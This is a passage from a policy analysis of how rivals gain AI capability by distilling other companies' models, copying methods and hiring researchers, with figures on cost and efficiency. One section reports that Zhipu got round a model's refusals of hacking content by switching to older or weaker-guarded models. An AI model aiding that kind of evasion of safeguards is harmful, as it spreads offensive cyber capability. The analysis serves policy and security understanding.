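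| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to its teacher, R1, on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but did badly on the other two. On GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score 25%, its score was less than nine points higher. Distillation seems to transfer methods for solving familiar kinds of problem much more easily than knowledge, which a small model has little room to store.

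The table doesn't include the Qwen models' scores before the training, so it shows how close the students came but not how much they gained. It also may not show what a rival could achieve, because DeepSeek was working with its own model and could see its full reasoning and, according to Epoch AI, its full token probabilities. But when DeepSeek released R1, it said it had fine-tuned the students on about 800,000 written examples, which an outsider with good traces could also do.

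That is about 4 billion tokens, since each example ran to around 5,000. If the teacher's output cost $25 per million tokens, the whole set would cost $100,000, or a hundredth of the $10 million at the top of RAND's OC4 budget. In the previous section, 10 billion tokens from a stolen model cost about $5,000 in chip rental, compared with $250,000 at this price. That saving is too small to justify stealing the weights. Alibaba's campaign, however, could have cost $38 million to $94 million at the same price, using Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The true bill was probably well below that, because much of an exchange is input, which costs less, and NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies cut their costs by buying subscriptions in bulk. Alibaba may still have spent more on Claude's answers than an OC4 team would spend trying to steal Claude.

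Epoch AI estimates how much compute distillation saves by looking for cases where the student kept about 95% of the teacher's performance across many tests, because it distrusts savings that differ greatly from test to test. On GPQA, the R1 students matched models that had used several times more pre-training compute, and on MATH the saving was a hundredfold or more. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but only part of that saving came from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to have several times fewer weights than the models that taught them. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some tests, particularly those that require recalling facts.

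Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce compute needs several-fold, while many Chinese companies have about a tenth of the leaders' compute. If the saving were fourfold and applied to everything, a company with a tenth of a rival's compute could train as if it had 40%. The saving wouldn't apply to everything, because the company still has to run experiments and serve users, so distillation narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

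### Is distillation the core or a head start?

CNAS agrees with the agencies that the gains are large, but its argument is mostly inference. It reasons that technically skilled companies in a highly competitive market have invested heavily in these campaigns, which would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. A researcher at Fudan University has said that Chinese companies must end their reliance on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer has said the practice is widespread. China's industry for selling expert-written data and practice environments for reinforcement learning is less developed than America's, so its developers may need to get that material elsewhere.

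CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the gains from distillation precisely. The obvious test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce that pattern, but so would focusing limited compute on commercially useful skills.

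A company buys a rival's answers when they are cheaper than the alternatives, so its spending on them also doesn't show that it couldn't manage without them. Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, points out that Western labs in effect distil from people, because they pay companies such as Scale and Mercor large sums to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of experts who could do the same, and he suspects that its companies use models instead because people are slower, more expensive and more annoying to organise.

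Millidge and Lambert also argue that reinforcement learning needs successful attempts to reinforce, and a weak model may hardly ever succeed. If a student solves a type of problem once in 10,000 tries, the developer has to generate 10,000 attempts, on average, to get one success. If training on some of the teacher's solutions raises the rate to one in 20, each success takes 20 attempts, or 500 times less compute. Distilled data provides this "cold start", and the student then improves on its own attempts. The saving is much smaller if the student already succeeds half the time, because raising that to 60% only reduces the attempts per success from 2 to about 1.7.

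The value of distillation depends heavily on where the student starts. Lambert thinks it is most useful when a model enters a new field, such as the physics tested by the CritPt benchmark, where American labs are far ahead. He also thinks distillation accounts for a shrinking share of a model's final performance, because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning and the best open models are already strong. Millidge points out that a model can learn to reason without being given example reasoning to start from. While developing R1, DeepSeek trained a reasoning model from a plain pre-trained one using only reinforcement learning, which worked, although less efficiently and with slightly odd results.

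Both men work on models that benefit from open research and synthetic data, and they have as clear an interest in playing distillation down as Anthropic has in playing it up. Still, their account of how training works is more specific than anything the agencies offer. It is hard to credit a model's abilities entirely to a rival's answers, because in this stage the student model learns from its own attempts, which no teacher can produce for it.

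A weakness in their argument is that the student has to make its own attempts, but the problems and grading can come from elsewhere. Millidge says the hard part of reinforcement learning is building reliable checks and varied practice environments that a model can't cheat, and he treats these as things a company builds for itself. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to help develop such environments and Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as graders during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much and help too little. He dismisses DeepSeek's grading requests in Anthropic's February report as too few to matter. He may be right about grading, but cost should matter less for writing tasks, because each task is written once and the student can attempt it thousands of times.

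Some of this help is programming rather than distillation. A developer that uses Claude to write its training software is using it as thousands of ordinary companies do. Because Chinese labs also get this kind of help, cutting off access could hurt them more than Millidge expects, even if he is right about the cold start. "Core" still looks too strong, because the agencies infer it from the size of the campaigns, which shows only how much the companies wanted the data.

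### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model at 2.8 trillion weights, on 16 July 2026 (Gordon, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, 2026). Six days later Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model, to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the charge and said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, because the dates are too close together.

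Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3's launch, and eWeek dates restrictions on the model to 12 June. At its average of 250,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot could have collected 750,000 in those three days, close to the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its R1 students. Using them before the launch would have been harder, because Moonshot must have finished most of K3's pre-training before Fable 5 existed, and fine-tuning is only the start of a long process of filtering, more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fable 5's answers could have added something near the end of K3's training, but they could hardly have been its foundation.

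Anthropic's evidence also counts against the agencies here. Its September report describes the Chinese campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, which rank below Fable. It says only one distillation case involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos class, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is Zhipu's. If Anthropic wanted to show how much Moonshot had taken, it had good reason to mention any use of Fable. The government may have seen traffic that Anthropic couldn't, since CNAS says developers may see little of the requests sent to their models through other companies' cloud platforms. Until the government publishes evidence of this, it is more reasonable to believe that K3 learned something from Opus than that it learned much from Fable.

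### Can a student pass its teacher?

K3 topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena, ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Arena's chief executive told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. DW reports that K3 matched or beat Claude in some tests. Moonshot itself said K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena's rankings rely on people's preferences between answers, and the raters in the 2023 study also thought the imitators were as good as ChatGPT, so the leaderboard is limited evidence of K3's ability.

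In principle, a student model can outperform its teacher. Suppose the teacher solves 60% of a set of problems and a program can check the answers. The developer can train the student on only the correct solutions, which are better on average than the teacher's full output. The student can then improve further by training on its own correct solutions. If it solves a problem once in 20 tries, it has about an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 tries (1 − 0.95³²). By repeating this process, the student can learn to solve problems the teacher could not. It can also learn from several teachers with different strengths.

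Lambert thinks a student model has already surpassed its teacher inside Anthropic. Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly, he says, because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. But it is easier for a company to pass its own older model than to pass a rival that keeps improving. A Chinese student model usually starts training after the teacher's release, and the rival may have a newer model by the time that training ends. Epoch AI therefore sees distillation mainly as a way to catch up, although a company that has caught up has a better chance of overtaking its rival with its own ideas.

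The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert says researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs make a student worse, and that the leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers. A smaller model sometimes works better, for reasons nobody fully understands. A state may therefore lose little by training on answers from a model that is a few months old.

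### What the provider still controls

A state that learns from a rival model's answers depends on what the rival is willing to sell. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American lab's best model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker, and got some of what it wanted. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it doesn't sell to the general public. This is a serious gap for an intelligence service that wants the best hacking model in the world.

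Anthropic says its own research shows that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the teacher's answers contained little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no figures, but if the effect is large, a state could get part of the way to a skill that the teacher's safeguards block by training on answers they allow. The student may also learn mistakes that its developer doesn't notice, because the NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation.

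The Chinese campaigns also leaked secrets to their rivals. Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude, so Anthropic could read one from a user it believes had ties to the Chinese military. The user had uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities, to track one person. DeepSeek passed on working login details for a Russian government database, along with police surveillance work from a Chinese city. Developers could avoid such leaks by sending only invented tasks, but a service that ran stolen weights on its own chips wouldn't have to rely on developers being careful.

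## How much do a rival's methods help without its weights?

A developer that trains on a rival's answers has to collect new ones each time the rival releases a better model, whereas a method keeps working. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both the idea and the code that implements it as part of an *algorithmic insight*, but exclude weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public.

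Epoch AI singles out two inventions by DeepSeek, a change to the architecture of the company's models and a recipe for reinforcement learning, as signs of great research taste.

### Two insights from DeepSeek

To choose the next token, a model uses information from all the earlier ones. In each layer of the network, it stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a "key" used to determine whether the token is relevant and a "value" holding the information to take from it. In a model with DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, the ordinary design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of 61 layers, or about 2 million per token. At two bytes a number, a 100,000-token document would fill 400 gigabytes, the whole memory of five H800 chips.

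DeepSeek's *multi-head latent attention* (MLA) stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, and the model computes the keys and values from them as needed. The same document then takes about 7 gigabytes. This comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many developers had already reduced the memory by making parts of the network share keys and values. Still, a chip that stores less data for each user can serve more users, or more agents on long tasks.

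The second invention concerns how a developer turns scores into training. In the older method, the developer trains another network alongside the model to predict what score each attempt should get, then rewards attempts that beat the prediction. That network is often as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) does without it. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the group:

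advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and the two correct ones score 1 while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, which is why a few good examples at the start help so much when a model almost never succeeds.

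An engineer could memorise the GRPO formula in a minute. MLA takes more work to copy because the developer has to build it into a new model and train that model from scratch.

### From a method to computing power

Researchers often express the value of an insight as *effective compute*, meaning the actual compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. A method that triples efficiency makes 10,000 chips do the work of 30,000. If the state buys another 10,000 chips the next year, its 20,000 do the work of 60,000, so the method's benefit has grown from 20,000 extra chips to 40,000 without another theft. The state can also use the method to train later models, unless a better method replaces it, whereas a stolen model stays as it was on the day it was copied.

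Gains from different insights multiply if they don't overlap, so a threefold and a twofold improvement make a sixfold one. But an insight only helps with the work it applies to. If GRPO-style savings tripled the efficiency of a stage that uses a fifth of a developer's compute, the total compute needed for the same work would fall to 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 87%, of its original level. That is an overall efficiency gain of about 15%.

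Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well, to illustrate how stealing a method differs from stealing weights. A spy who obtained it before its developers published it would have had no model to deploy, but the spy's country could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful. They describe this as the capacity to build frontier AI rather than use one instance of it, and consider certain insights strategically more valuable than any single model. A thief without the compute, data and engineers to use an insight could still sell it to someone who has them.

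### How fast methods improve

The value of stealing a rival's methods depends on how far ahead those methods are, and therefore on how quickly methods improve. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement per year, which they round to three. The estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement per year.

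Epoch AI has also put the rate at about sixfold, just above the top of that range. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, estimates that what it calls catch-up progress is 16-fold to 60-fold per year.

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates measure different things. The threefold estimate tracks how well models predict text, which mainly reflects pre-training, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models. The catch-up estimate measures the compute a later developer needs to match a capability someone else has already reached. That developer can use whatever has become available since, including better data and the answers of stronger models. A fast catch-up rate therefore doesn't mean that the leaders' own methods improve 60-fold per year, and a thief who took only their methods would get only part of the gain.

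These estimates imply very different delays for followers. Suppose a developer can use a tenth of the compute that went into today's best model. If the compute required to match that model falls threefold per year, the developer can match it in about 25 months. At 16-fold it takes ten months, and at 60-fold a little under seven, though the leader will have a newer model by then.

### How methods get out

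Many insights reach rivals without theft. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, in 2017. DeepSeek published MLA and GRPO. When a developer releases a model's weights, it also has to release the architecture, and many developers add a technical report on the training. Developers usually leave out the training data, and often the details that took longest to get right.

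Outsiders can also infer methods from a finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a model's test results, answers and response speed can reveal part of its architecture. The idea of a reasoning model was obvious to anyone who used one, though a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

OpenAI's o1 is the best example. When OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users and kept the training recipe secret, but said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that results kept improving with more of it. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. It released the full R1, with weights and a paper, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview. Moonshot released a reasoning model the same day. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that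 training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, though it calls the o1 figure speculative.

Epoch thinks such quick imitation may come from a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's success persuades others that the same thing is possible and worth trying. It also cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

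Most followers would probably need more than four months. DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, so it already had much of the method, and OpenAI also suspected it of training on o1's outputs. A laboratory with weaker researchers would have needed longer even if OpenAI had published everything.

### Why insights are harder to guard than weights

Companies manage to keep the remaining insights secret, so a state has to steal them or hire people who know them. RAND held a workshop on protecting such insights in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on the workshop and a literature review to list 44 ways to get at an insight. Six are specific to insights, including coaxing one out of an employee in conversation, learning it from a former employee, and reading it over someone's shoulder.

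They find insights harder to contain than weights for two main reasons. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers need insights to do their work, so these spread across laptops, code, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Many insights are also very small, whereas weights take up terabytes. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Experts rated several routes to insights, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, as feasible even for amateurs because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

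In response, RAND proposes five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop attackers at the same-numbered level of operational capacity. Each includes the protections from the same-numbered level of weight security and adds others.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that watches important devices and networks for intruders |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; formal exit procedures for departing staff |
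| ISL3 | Sensitivity labels on documents; no personal devices or removable drives; monitoring for unusual employee behaviour |
| ISL4 | Soundproofed and radio-shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel; planted false information that reveals who leaked it |
| ISL5 | No remote work on insights; living quarters on site; nobody with access to more than one of the most secret compartments |

The central idea is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research so that no single insider can take all of it. Researchers would dislike this measure most, since they often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about whether the upper levels are worth the lost productivity. Those who had worked in intelligence considered shielded, soundproofed buildings essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were.

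The scale rests on the judgement of about twenty people, and RAND doesn't estimate what the theft of any insight would cost a company. But the basic comparison with weights is convincing. RAND suggests that some companies might reasonably protect their weights at level 4 and their insights at level 2, and a state would then need much less effort to get the insights than the weights.

### The case of Linwei Ding

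The best-documented theft of this kind in AI was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered the designs of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

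While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, then founded and ran another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document as saying of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his Google identity card while he was in China, to make it look as if he was in the office.

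In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent to benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts. He wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023, months after he had copied the files, Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

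Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. It said MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, had funded Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan (The Straits Times, *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

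Ding needed no special tools and very little money to take the files, which he copied for about a year while working at Google. But his lawyers say that Zhisuan is now defunct, and there is no public evidence that it built anything comparable to Google's systems. A plan for connecting thousands of chips is of limited use to a start-up that doesn't have them, though the files might have been worth much more to a large Chinese developer. Ding's failure is also a poor guide to other thefts, because a competent thief working for an intelligence service would be less likely to boast to investors or end up in court.

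### Secrets or weights?

In June 2024, three months before o1 was released, Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that protecting algorithmic secrets was arguably more important at the time than protecting weights, because existing models would soon be out of date. He thought the laboratories were just then discovering how to get past a coming shortage of training text, and that these discoveries would shape everything built afterwards. If American laboratories kept their secrets, he expected them to be years ahead by default. He estimated that efficiency was improving about threefold per year, so such a lead could be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times more compute. The weight theft he feared most was of a future model that could do AI research itself.

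He was right that an important discovery was close, since reinforcement learning for reasoning changed the whole field within months, but he was wrong about how long secrecy would protect it. How much that matters depends on the rate of progress. If methods improve by a factor *r* per year and a follower is *d* years behind, stealing all the leader's methods multiplies the follower's effective compute by *r*^*d*.

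| Leader's head start in methods | Gain from stealing them, at 3× per year | Gain at 6× per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4× | 1.8× |
| 1 year | 3× | 6× |
| 2 years | 9× | 36× |

Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain needs a head start of about two years at the slower rate, and a four-month head start gives less than a doubling. However, o1 was a very visible breakthrough. A company's less obvious improvements to its data or training code might keep it ahead for much longer, because outsiders don't know to look for them.

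Epoch AI doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Leaders can copy their followers too, especially when the followers publish their models. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving. In practice, followers also use a lot of compute to work out what to do. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy the leaders' methods.

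The two-way flow of methods is a weaker argument against theft than against ordinary imitation. American companies can learn from what DeepSeek publishes while keeping their own methods private. Stolen documents would give China those private methods, along with records of failed experiments that could save it some spending. It would still have to test the methods on its own chips and at its own scale. Epoch adds that some innovations, including the transformer, save more for developers with more compute, so the leader might gain more from a method than the state that stole it.

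R1 is the best evidence against Epoch's view, since it rivalled o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. Epoch accepts that a breakthrough as large as reasoning might let followers close the gap, though it thinks most innovations bring far smaller gains. But OpenAI announced o3, o1's successor, on 20 December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. A state that had stolen o1's weights in September would have had a reasoning model about four months before it could download one from DeepSeek for free.

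## What does hiring a rival's researchers bring?

A state that obtains a rival's written methods still needs people who can make them work. Those people rely on *tacit knowledge*, know-how they haven't written down, often because it is hard to put into words.

When the measured error suddenly jumps three weeks into a large training run, an engineer who has watched a dozen such runs can often tell the cause from the shape of the error curve. The model may recover by itself within an hour. A faulty chip may be producing wrong numbers. Or each adjustment to the weights may be too large, in which case the team should go back to a saved copy and continue with smaller ones. A team without that experience may have to try each remedy in turn. If it has 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, every lost week costs about $3.4 million.

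Knowing what has failed may be worth even more. Researchers publish what works and often mention their failures only in chat messages, if at all. Epoch AI says that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Suppose a developer uses 7,000 of its 10,000 chips for experiments, and a recruit from a leading laboratory can tell it which third of those it has planned will fail. That frees about 2,300 chips, which would rent for around $41 million a year. The real saving would probably be smaller, because an idea that failed in one company's model may work in another's.

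Stolen weights don't include this knowledge, and stolen documents contain only some of it. A recruit can explain an odd line of code, notice when a method doesn't suit the new employer's chips, and suggest what to try next. But each person knows only part of the process. A reinforcement learning researcher may know little about how their old company chose its pre-training data, so a state would need several recruits, or one who can lead a capable team it already has.

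### Where Chinese AI researchers work

China has an unusually large number of potential recruits. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

Most top Chinese AI researchers who work in America stay there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. The ten included two founders of start-ups, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, started Moonshot in 2023.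 He had been a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon and an intern at Google Brain and Meta, according to the think tank CEPA. He returned to China with excellent research training, but he had never held a senior job at a rival laboratory.

Other figures suggest that more people are returning. The Economist found that the share of Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees who had returned rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to The Business Times' *The Returnees*. That analysis also used NeurIPS authors, and leading American companies now publish less of their work, so some of the people who stayed may have dropped out of the sample. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that three recruiters had helped more than 30 researchers move from the United States to China in the previous 12 months, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to Segye Ilbo's *17-Year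 Google Researcher and Key OpenAI Talent Also Head to China*. Three recruiters handle only part of the market, but a rise that steep is probably real.

Many of China's best researchers never leave. Half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS in 2025 had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, according to data cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They could trace the careers of 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The share was 55.2% a year earlier, when the study covered 223 authors.

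The same study shows that foreign experience still matters. Eighty of the authors had held an American affiliation, and their work was cited more than that of any other group. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole recorded careers in China, so the core team may have more foreign experience than the staff as a whole. However, an affiliation can be with a university as well as a company, so the figures don't show how many people brought know-how from a rival laboratory. Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This doesn't measure how often researchers return from America, because everyone in the sample had written papers for a Chinese company.

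### Senior moves and what they cost

Several of the people who moved in 2025 and 2026 had worked on the leading American models.

| Researcher | Former employer | New employer | Date | Work in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | Google, for 17 years | ByteDance | February 2025 | Leads basic research at Seed, its main AI unit |
| Yao Shunyu (also called Vinces Yao) | OpenAI | Tencent | Appointed December 2025 | Chief AI scientist; heads the AI infrastructure and language-model departments |
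| Zhou Hao | Google DeepMind | Alibaba | January 2026 | Works at its Tongyi laboratory |
| Tian Yonglong | OpenAI | Tencent | July 2026 | Develops models that handle images and text |

Zhou had led reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, according to The Business Times, so he knows the stage of training that companies publish least about. Yao worked on two OpenAI agents, one that operates a computer and one that researches and writes reports. According to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he reports directly to Tencent's president. Zheng (2026), in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*, identified Tian as the second former OpenAI researcher to join Tencent. Tencent says that activity around its Hunyuan language model has increased significantly since Yao joined, but this is the company's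 own account and is weak evidence of the model's quality.

Junior researchers have a financial reason to stay in America. Epoch AI estimates that they earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, the American salaries are still around twice as high. Epoch guesses that the pay gap is partly why most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

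The pay gap is narrower for senior people. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore said that leading Chinese technology companies were offering 2 million to 3 million yuan a year (roughly $280,000 to $420,000) for jobs managing technical teams. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports packages of up to 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) for elite specialists. The Decoder's *Tencent poaches AI researcher from OpenAI* reports that Chinese media speculated Yao's package was worth more than 100 million yuan (about $14 million), which Tencent called a rumour. Recruiters told the Financial Times that a Chinese offer sometimes buys more than a Silicon Valley one after tax and living costs.

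Chinese companies also offer control. Wu and Yao got whole research organisations to run, which few people at an American laboratory do. The AI scientist Zhu Song-Chun, who returned to China in 2020 after 28 years in America, told a friend that China had given him resources he could never have got in the United States. Politics also gives some researchers a reason to leave. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent working in America across many fields, 72% said they didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving, Segye Ilbo reports.

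After a recruit arrives, the know-how spreads to other companies. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year, and about 30 of them joined Tencent. That is a loss for ByteDance but not for China, since whatever Wu taught his team at Seed can now help Tencent too. The same thing happens in America, where the leading companies hire from one small pool of researchers, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

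### Keeping researchers at home

Beijing worries about losing its own people. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese regulators thought the company had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core technical staff and related data with it. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) reports that in April 2026 officials told Meta to unwind the purchase and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

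The limits on travel have tightened in stages:

- In 2025 Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives the reported reasons as fear of leaks, of American companies buying valuable technology, and of the United States detaining executives as bargaining chips.
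- By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose them partly by their importance to the country, not just by rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*.
- From 1 July new investment rules restricted companies from sending technical staff across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* describes.
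- By September some of these people's spouses and children needed approval too, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*. On 15 September China also brought in exit bans for anyone it considers a danger to its "industrial or technological security", The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports.

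A government probably wouldn't restrict its researchers' travel if it thought everything valuable in AI was in files. But the limits may also make recruitment harder. A researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider that he, his wife and his children might need permission to leave again. Damien Ma, who directs the research centre Carnegie China, argues that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

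### The lithography project

The clearest example of a state using a rival's former staff to copy a technology comes from chipmaking. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML has mastered these machines, which cost about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers (full account in Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

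In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts who worked in other countries. The lowest signing bonuses were between 3 million and 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000), and recruiters also offered help with buying a home. The drive targeted recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff, who had the knowledge but fewer professional obligations. The recruits included ASML's former head of light-source technology, whose team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Inside the Shenzhen laboratory, engineers worked under false names. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled parts from older machines, with a camera above each desk filming the work.

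Nobody has published the total cost. If China had paid 100 veterans a $700,000 bonus each, the bonuses would have come to $70 million, less than a third of the price of one ASML machine. Most of the money must have gone to other things, since the wider effort involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes across the country.

The prototype was ready in early 2025, about six years after the recruitment drive began. It fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The main problem was that the researchers had struggled to get optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. The government wants working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype to commercial chips, so even 2030 would be much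 faster.

Reuters's account relies on unnamed sources, and the Chinese authorities didn't respond to its questions. The sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The recruits understood the machine but couldn't supply Zeiss's optics, and the lack of them has held up the project ever since. An AI researcher who moves to China has a similar problem with chips. AI work should otherwise go faster, because researchers can test a new training method in days, while an EUV mirror takes months to make.

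### Cheap, lawful and slow

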